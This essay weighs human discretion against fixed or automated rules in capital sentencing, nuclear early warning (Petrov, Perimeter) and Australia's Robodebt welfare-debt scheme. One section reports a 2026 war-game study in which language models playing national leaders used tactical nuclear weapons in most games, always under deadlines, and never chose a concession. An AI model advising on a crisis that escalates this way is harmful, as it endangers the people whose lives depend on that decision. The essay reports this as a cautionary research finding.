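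Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, read the history differently. He argued that one stubborn juror can block a conviction, so the refusals might reflect the views of only a small minority, and that many people had accepted jury discretion because they wanted fewer guilty defendants to go free. The three justices replied that an acquittal also needs a unanimous jury. On either reading, some jurors who could not openly override the rule did so covertly by refusing to convict. The people working within an automated system could likewise find covert ways around its rules, even if its designer claims to have removed discretion.

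The justices' last reason was the finality of death. They thought that death differs from life imprisonment more than a hundred-year term differs from one of a year or two, and that this difference calls for more reliability in deciding whether death is the right sentence for a particular person. This resembles Sunstein's second reason for caution, that some losses differ in kind from others. But finality alone is an argument for reliability rather than discretion, and a fixed rule might be more reliable. To support discretion, the argument also needs the premise that no legislature can specify in advance all the facts that should count.

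### Facts that no list contains

The Court developed that premise in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978). Four justices concluded that a state can't stop the sentencing judge or jury from considering mitigating evidence, which is any aspect of the defendant's character or record, or any circumstance of the crime, that he offers as a reason to spare his life.

One argument for individual judgment is that rules are incomplete. A year before *Furman*, when the Court still accepted open discretion, Justice John Marshall Harlan said that "no list of circumstances would ever be really complete". Justice Harry Blackmun quoted him when the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) refused to hear *Callins v. Collins*, and gave a 1989 Texas case, *Penry v. Lynaugh*, as an illustration. Texas asked jurors three fixed questions and required a death sentence if they unanimously answered yes to each. The questions did not let the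 jury give full weight to Penry's evidence of intellectual disability and childhood abuse. The Court held his sentence unconstitutional because of these limits, which Texas had adopted to comply with *Furman*.

A legislature could repair that gap by adding a fourth question, and software can take in far more facts than a jury instruction. So the argument that rules are incomplete gets weaker as rules get longer, much as Li's operational *metis* gives way to better systems. Mercy is harder to replace. White wrote of juries that spare a defendant for "factors too intangible to write into a statute". On this view, a condemned man is owed a hearing before someone he could move. A model might predict quite well which defendants a jury would spare, but it would do so from how jurors had responded to other people. However, nobody can check a decision that rests on intangible factors, and a juror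 who spares one man out of compassion may feel none for the next because of his race.

### Discretion that can only spare

The Court upheld Georgia's law in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) on the same day it struck down North Carolina's. Georgia used what lawyers call guided discretion. After a guilty verdict, the jury hears evidence on the sentence in a separate hearing. It can't consider death unless it finds, beyond reasonable doubt, at least one aggravating circumstance listed in the statute, such as killing for money or killing a police officer. The defendant may offer any evidence for mercy. The state's supreme court then reviews every death sentence to check whether prejudice influenced it, whether the evidence supports it, and whether it is proportionate to the sentences in similar cases.

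The rule sets a threshold below which nobody can be sentenced to death, and above it people may use discretion only to show leniency. Prosecutors can decline to seek death, and jurors can decline to impose it. A court can reverse a death sentence, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *McCleskey* that an act of leniency is final. If a first jury chooses life, for example, the state can't seek death at a second trial. Clemency, the power of a governor or a board to reduce a sentence, can turn a death sentence into imprisonment but never the reverse. It is also the last review before the execution.

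This design is attractive for irreversible decisions because a careless or hostile official can fail to help the defendant but can't condemn someone the rule would have spared. However, it does not secure equal treatment. *McCleskey* quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis on this point: "the power to be lenient [also] is the power to discriminate". Suppose a rule would condemn 100 people who killed white victims and 100 equally guilty people who killed black victims, and juries spare 60 of the first group and 80 of the second. Killers of white victims then die twice as often, even though nobody dies whom the rule would have spared.

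### The Baldus study

Warren McCleskey, a black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a furniture store robbery. His lawyers relied on research by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had collected data on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Before any adjustment, the death sentence rates were as follows.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received death |
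|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Across all cases, white defendants received death more often than black ones (7% against 4%), because relatively few black defendants had killed white people. The race of the victim mattered much more. Baldus's team gathered 230 other variables that might explain the gap. In a model that controlled for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. This is a ratio of odds, so the difference in probabilities was smaller than the opinions' phrase "4.3 times as likely" suggests. Justice William Brennan's dissent gives adjusted death-sentence rates of 11% for white victims and 5% for black ones. At those rates, about six of every eleven people sentenced to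 death for killing a white person would have been spared if the victim had been black.

The racial gap was widest where juries had a real choice. The researchers sorted cases into eight levels by how aggravated the crime was. Juries imposed death in none of the 88 cases at the two lowest levels and in 88% of the 58 cases at the highest. Baldus testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most extreme cases. In the middle range, where he placed McCleskey's case, the death sentencing rate was 34% when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was black. Brennan connected this with an older finding by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel that when the evidence is close, jurors tend to follow their feelings while believing they are only resolving doubts about the evidence.

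A federal trial judge thought the study worthless to McCleskey's claim. Some records were incomplete, the effect of race lost much of its statistical significance when the researchers added twenty more variables, and their largest model accounted for less than half of the variation in sentences. Brennan answered that Baldus had run further analyses to address the judge's criticisms, and that all of them confirmed the original conclusions. The Supreme Court assumed that the statistics were sound but still ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. It held that he had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, which he couldn't do with averages. The majority also feared that a ruling for him would lead to similar challenges to other kinds of sentence.

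Brennan had the stronger argument on one point. He noted that in *Woodson* the Court had struck down a law partly because juries *might* apply it arbitrarily, without requiring proof that they had, whereas McCleskey presented statistical evidence and lost. The majority's demand for proof in the individual case is also nearly impossible to meet, because lawyers aren't allowed to question jurors about their motives. Nor can an auditor rerun a jury's decision on the same file with a different victim, as they could with a fixed rule.

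Later discretion, through appeals and clemency, does not appear to have corrected the disparity in jury sentences. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed Baldus's cases to the end of the legal process and found in 2019 that people convicted of killing white victims were 17 times as likely to be executed as those convicted of killing Black victims. That ratio rests on few executions, since Georgia executed 22 of the 972 defendants in the white-victim group.

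### Blackmun's change of mind

Blackmun had dissented in both *Furman* and *Woodson*, voting to keep open discretion in the first and a mandatory rule in the second. In 1994 he rejected both. Bruce Callins had shot and killed a man while robbing the customers of a Texas bar. *Callins v. Collins*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, records that the Court refused his appeal by eight votes to one. Blackmun, the lone dissenter, declared that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Texas executed Callins in May 1997, according to Milestone Documents' *Harry Blackmun*.

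His argument starts from two demands the Court had made. Death sentences must be consistent, which requires limits on discretion, and they must fit the individual, which requires that jurors be free to act on any reason for mercy. A procedure strict enough to remove arbitrariness would prevent jurors from giving full weight to the defendant before them, and the discretion they need to do so would again let prejudice affect sentences. He concluded that because the state can't meet both demands, it can't constitutionally execute anyone.

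Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the Court's two requirements conflicted but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that because the Fifth Amendment plainly contemplates capital punishment, at least one of the requirements must be wrong if together they forbid it.

In *McCleskey*, Stevens had proposed keeping the death penalty only for the categories of murder in which prosecutors and juries consistently chose it regardless of the victim's race. The majority objected that this would create a new borderline, and by 1994 Blackmun thought that narrowing the pool reduced arbitrary sentences without eliminating them. Blackmun was right, but his objection defeats the proposal only if no arbitrariness is tolerable. Baldus's figures suggest that a narrower rule would have removed most of the racial gap, because the gap lay mainly among murders in the middle range of severity.

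### Machine judges and uncertain values

Scholars are now having a similar debate about whether people have a right to a human judge. Defenders of human judges say that a machine can't give the explanations that a court owes to the people before it. Defenders of machines reply that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. The legal scholar Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that both sides overlook normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known.

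Suppose a judge in a capital case thinks it 60% likely that justice slightly favours death, valued at 10 units, and 40% likely that executing the man would be a grave wrong, valued at −100. She values the execution at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so she spares him. (The sum assumes that the two moral views share a scale, which philosophers dispute.) She has acted on the view she thinks less likely, and a written opinion that simply defended leniency would misdescribe how she decided. For reasons like this, Cox doubts that human judges generally give the explanations that people demand of machines.

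A machine whose designers had chosen the more likely view as its objective would value the same execution at +10 and recommend it. Cox objects that fixing a machine's objective in advance ignores how much is at stake if the objective is wrong. This is a strong objection to a single fixed goal, and North Carolina's legislature had written something close to one. The objection is weaker against software that weighs several moral views, though someone would still have to choose the weights. Deferring to a person does not remove the difficulty either. In the off-switch game, the robot was unsure what its owner valued but the owner knew, whereas Cox's judge is also uncertain about what to value.

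The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes choices that would stay difficult even without such uncertainty. In what she calls a hard choice, each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and they are not equally good. A slightly higher salary would break a tie between two equally good jobs, but it need not settle whether to become a doctor or an architect. Chang calls such options "on a par". More data can't rank them, and a coin toss is not an acceptable way to choose between them, though she thinks it would be if uncertainty were the only problem. She proposes designing machines to detect hard choices and bring in a person when they arise.

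Some capital cases may be hard choices of this kind, in which jurors weigh a terrible crime against a ruined childhood. They would tend to fall in the middle of Baldus's scale, where the victim's race made the most difference. A system built on Chang's proposal would therefore send people the cases in which prejudice can most affect the outcome. If jurors can't rank death and prison in such a case, a state could instead sentence everyone in the middle range to prison, much as Stevens's proposal would have done. That would treat the killers of black and white victims alike and leave time to correct a mistaken conviction. But no jury could then impose death in a middle-range case, however strongly its members believed the murderer deserved it.

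## Nuclear warning and launch: keeping a person in the decision

Lawyers usually have years between a death sentence and an execution to look for mistakes. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. A government that wants to fire its own missiles before an attack destroys them has to detect the launch, check the warning and decide within that time. During the Cold War both superpowers built computerised warning systems for this, and both systems gave false alarms.

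### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite network. The satellites looked for the heat of rocket exhaust above American missile fields. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and the display showed the highest reliability rating for them.

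Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack, so that they could inform the General Staff and, through it, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. He could not launch anything himself. Under his instructions, he had to pass on a warning like this one as genuine. Accounts differ on what he did instead. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. Petrov told interviewers that he telephoned his superiors and reported the alarm as a malfunction.

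He gave several reasons for thinking the alarm was false. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He was an engineer who knew the system well and thought it had gone into service too early. Operators studying the satellite's optical images could not see any missile trails. Ground radars also showed nothing, though they could not have detected a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

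A programmer could have written most of Petrov's reasoning into the software, including a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack. But such a rule would be dangerous if an enemy learned of it, because firing a few missiles at the leadership could be a sensible way to start a war. Petrov's guess about American intentions was reasonable, but it could have been wrong.

How close the alarm came to causing a launch is still disputed. Petrov reduced the risk of war, but nobody knows by how much. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from him could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no such decision could have rested on a single source, because it required confirmation from other systems, such as the radars. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the radars would have detected no missiles.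 However, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leadership was unusually afraid of an American attack.

The American system had failed in other ways. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that no sensor had detected a launch. Software could make the same check, so these cases support having a second source of evidence more than having a person in the decision.

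### Why a reliable alarm is usually false

Suppose, for illustration, that a country suffers a nuclear attack on one day in 36,500, or about once a century. Its warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. Over 36,500 days, it would produce about 0.99 true alarms and 36.5 false ones, so only 2.6% of its alarms would be real, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days.

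More generally, if p is the chance of an attack that day, d the share of attacks that the system detects and a the share of quiet days with a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

The answer depends heavily on p and on whether there is other evidence.

| Circumstances | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one system | 2.6% |
| Ordinary day, false alarms ten times rarer | 21% |
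| Ordinary day, a second independent system agrees | 96% |
| Tense day, chance of attack 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Severe crisis, chance of attack 1 in 100 | 91% |

Petrov later described his decision as a 50-50 guess at best. Those odds would be about right for a tense day with one alarm and no other evidence, but the small number of missiles should have lowered his estimate of the chance that the attack was real.

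Whether to launch depends on the possible losses as well as the chance of an attack. At a 2.6% chance, launching at once makes sense only if failing to launch before a real attack lands is about 37 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That is hard to believe of a country whose submarines could retaliate a day later. In the severe crisis, by the same calculation, launching makes sense unless the mistaken war is at least ten times as bad as failing to launch in time. A rule that suits ordinary days can therefore be disastrous in a crisis, and vice versa.

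### What one rescue can prove

Petrov's decision shows that a person can stop a false alarm, but it is weak evidence of how often people do. If only one officer in five would have stopped that alarm, the same outcome would still have had a one-in-five chance. Even counting 1979 and 1980 as rescues gives only three successes, and people who caught just 37% of such alarms would catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The sample is also biased, because a failure might have left nobody to study it. Petrov thought the result had depended on who was on duty. He told interviewers that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education.

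A good reviewer stops wrong acts more often than right ones. Every alarm of a full-scale attack so far has been false, so past cases cannot show whether officers can tell a real attack from a false alarm, and more false alarms caught in time would not change that. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would have a perfect record, and nobody knows what Petrov would have done if the five missiles had been real.

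### The argument for removing discretion

A threat to retaliate has to be believable before an attack, but carrying it out afterwards may achieve nothing except more deaths. A leader who still has a choice might therefore decline to retaliate, and an enemy who expects her to decline might attack. If she has no choice, the enemy can't count on her declining. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed this line of thought, compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which one driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to machines. A computer takes no account of whether a nuclear strike has become pointless unless someone programs it to, so a threat that a computer will carry out may be more credible than one that depends on a person.

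The option-value calculations for houses and forests are of limited use here because an enemy, unlike a forest, may change its behaviour when a government keeps its options open. Discretion can lower the loss from a false alarm but also raise the chance of a real attack.

How much automation adds to deterrence depends on how doubtful the threat was without it. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if nobody retaliated and lose 100 if somebody did. Attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below one in eleven. A leader who might well retaliate after her cities were destroyed would probably deter the attack already, so automation would add very little. It could add more to a threat that few people believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a small ally.

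Another argument for automating retaliation is that a first strike could kill everyone with authority to respond, or cut their communications. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that faster and stealthier weapons leave so little time that the United States may need an automated response system of its own. Automation could also give a leader more time to decide whether to launch, because she has less reason to act on an uncertain warning if she knows that retaliation will happen even after her death.

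Opponents answer that such a system can fail or be attacked by an enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz report war games by Schneider and colleagues in which many players exploited a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command when they could. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups able to exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate after a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as only partly automatic, though Western writers often call it Dead Hand, which suggests a fully automatic machine.

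1. Someone had to turn the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors then looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. After detecting one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

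The bunker crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. People were still involved at the beginning and end of the process, but the machine determined who had authority in between.

Sunlight on clouds could not have started this sequence, because Perimeter was designed to detect explosions that had already happened. It also required a separate sign, the loss of contact with Moscow. However, the official in the bunker could hardly have investigated a doubtful warning, though he could have refused to act on it. Unlike Petrov, he would have had no superior to telephone and perhaps no information beyond what the system gave him.

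The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed former Soviet engineers, reported in 2009 that Perimeter's designers wanted to restrain leaders who might otherwise launch too soon. The Soviet government did not announce the system. That secrecy fits the designers' purpose better than it fits Schelling's idea of deterring an opponent by giving up control, which works only if the opponent knows about it.

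### Testing whether automated threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the credibility argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read versions in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, either under human control or through an AI system that would launch automatically.

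In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO ignored the threat 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat under human control. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed ignoring the threat, compared with 10.9% in the other group. The automated group also put the risk of an accidental strike more than 13 points higher. The wording may have exaggerated these differences, since one group read that a computer would make the final decision and the other read that Putin would. A second experiment, in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, left those sentences out. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

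In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both explicit threats in random order. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other, a negligible difference. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a shift of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

This result counts against the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The experiment also involved a threat made to protect a conquest, so it provides little evidence about whether a system like Perimeter deters a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they warn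 that governments may be tempted to adopt it.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

An AI system could also advise the person who decides. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced a move and made one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

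Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, a figure that news reports often repeat. It includes alerts and posturing in which nobody used a weapon. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation escalated moves that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

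GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it restrained, but real warnings of attack come with a deadline.

The study is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, one of whom was meant to be unpredictable. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. Losing has no consequences for a model outside the game, so it may treat conceding as simple failure. The results are a reason to distrust a model's advice until someone has tested it under pressure,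 but they aren't enough to predict what a model would recommend in a real war.

### What governments have promised

The United States made the broadest commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised that a person will take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year.

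The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was narrower. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House wording, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary echoed it. The statement has no equivalent of the word "informing", so a president could keep the promise while relying entirely on automated warnings. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, though he thought it showed shared intent.

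In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which asks that only people control nuclear command systems and that AI never start a strike by itself. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru reports in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution because its vague language could restrict military development. The site does not specify which of these states voted against it and which abstained, and its account needs checking against the official voting record.

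Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, there were signs of a firmer agreement. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders' declaration of 19 November promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

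US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Donald Trump and Xi separately agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and "major" would need defining. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

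### What "human control" leaves open

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision, and most of the automation comes before it. The American promise of 2022 also covers the steps that inform the president, but it leaves open how much of that work software may do. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, says that AI has to be present throughout nuclear command, control and communications, and that it will greatly improve early warning. He would leave only the decision to use the weapons to the president. Better warning would help, but in the illustrative figures, a tenfold cut in false alarms still leaves 79% of alarms false. Officers who hear fewer false alarms may also be more likely to believe the next one, and automation bias would add to that risk.

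Software can also estimate how likely an attack was before any alarm. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and that this bias contributed to the Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in November 1983. If such bias raised the estimated chance of an attack from one in 36,500 to one in 100, the calculated probability that an alarm was real would rise from 2.6% to 91%, even though the satellites were no more reliable. A leader who saw only the 91% figure would have full control of the decision but be badly misinformed.

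A person checking an alarm would need to see what each sensor had reported before any software combined the reports, along with the assumptions behind any estimate. They would also need officers who could express doubt without being punished. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him afterwards for failing to keep up his log. Even then, some of the new risks would be hard to check. US and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which would let one ask the other whether it had attacked. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident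 and who would sit at each end.

A promise that the president will have the final say does little to protect her discretion if she has only five minutes to decide. Weapons that can survive a first strike do more, because they let her wait until radars have confirmed the attack or the missiles have failed to arrive. Submarines give her that time now. The ChinaTalk discussion raises the possibility that future AI could help an enemy find them. A president who feared losing her submarines would again have to decide before she knew whether the alarm was real.

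## Australia's Robodebt scheme: removing the human check from welfare debts

Australia's Department of Human Services largely automated welfare debts between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Such debts look fairly safe to automate because a government can refund a false debt, whereas it can't call back missiles launched on a false alarm. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved compensation for the scheme, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

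### How the department raised debts

Australian employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the financial year (July to June). People on benefits tell the welfare agency what they earned each fortnight. The agency had already compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt, and it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the description of this earlier process by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme.

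1. The department picked about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.
2. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation.
3. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.
4. The officer then decided whether the person owed anything.

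Robodebt replaced most of this with an online process, which the department launched fully in September 2016.

1. Software compared the records and picked out discrepancies. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.
2. A letter told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
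4. If the resulting income was too high for the benefit the person had received in any fortnight, the software recorded a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.
5. The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, sending debt collectors or seizing tax refunds.

Nobody had to read the file, speak to the person or ask the employer before the debt took effect. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. By the end of 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

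Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistle-blower's claim from January 2017 that staff could not check the automated results against evidence that people or employers had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the whistle-blower's claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

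### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. She reports her earnings correctly throughout. Her employer gives the tax office the right total but lists the whole financial year as the period of employment, which the tax rules allowed.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
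| What averaging shows each fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | Full rate |

Suppose, using invented rates, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by A$450, so the software would calculate that the department overpaid her by that amount in each of 13 fortnights. Her false debt would be A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit then.

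The software can produce this debt without any false data because it treats an annual total as a steady wage. If the employer had listed July to December as the period, the software would have spread her earnings over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an academic who reported to the Commission, points out that many people on benefits don't have steady full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

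The rule was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person agreed that the figure was right.

### Making people disprove the debt

Officers had previously needed to find evidence of a debt, but Robodebt required the person to find evidence against it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

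Many people never saw the letter. The department wrote to the postal addresses and online accounts in its records, but people who had left benefits years earlier might have moved or stopped checking the account. When nobody replied, the software averaged the person's income, much as officials in Atlanta went ahead with demolition after their letters came back. Replying could also harm people, because if they truthfully confirmed the annual total, the software averaged it, and they got no warning that it would.

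The department could have foreseen how often this would happen. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Commission concluded that if the response rate were the same in the full scheme, 60% of interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

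### Savings and warnings

The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The forecast also seems to have relied on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant as many debts. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year. Those files had probably yielded most of the money.

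The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the scheme never reached its savings target. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme, the Commission put its net cost to the government at A$565 million.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the Act. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the policy department while the two departments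 were preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

### Appeals that corrected one debt at a time

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Appealing took confidence and some understanding of how the debt had arisen, which the debt notices did not explain. If 2% of people with false debts appealed and all of them won, the other 98% would still have false debts unless the department applied the rulings to them too.

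Beach refers to numerous decisions in which tribunal members rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The department obtained other evidence for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because it disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to the policy department, which could have considered appealing to the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

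The Ombudsman began investigating the whole scheme in early 2017, but he depended on the two departments for information. They gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and explained away the 2014 advice by claiming the scheme had since changed. His report in April concluded that the software's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it against their critics. In August 2018, a private law firm told the policy department in a draft opinion that averaging was not lawful. The department never asked for a final version.

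Two Federal Court cases changed the government's position. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who rejected averaging in September. On 19 November, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The settlement of the second case, *Amato*, became formal shortly afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

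An agency that can cancel any debt under appeal can avoid a ruling on its method for a long time while it keeps collecting other debts. People who had received averaged debts started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. A class action is harder to avoid this way, because cancelling one person's debt does not end the other people's claims.

### What the refunds could not restore

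In 2020 the government agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. The Commission put the refunds at A$746 million and the total written off at A$1.751 billion, both slightly below Beach's figures. The first settlement of the class action, which the court approved in June 2021, added A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest and notes that it included legal costs.

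The Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government signed a new one, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. This includes A$475 million for compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the challenge. People who had paid all or part of a false debt can generally choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, as the department is now called, gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individual assessments, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait twelve years for compensation.

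The refunds did not undo all the harm the debts had caused. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay within weeks. A refund several years later does not bring back the car, or a job its owner could reach only by driving. People who could have cleared themselves with old payslips no longer had them. Even those who did clear themselves went through a slow, stressful process, and others felt ashamed at being accused of owing money.

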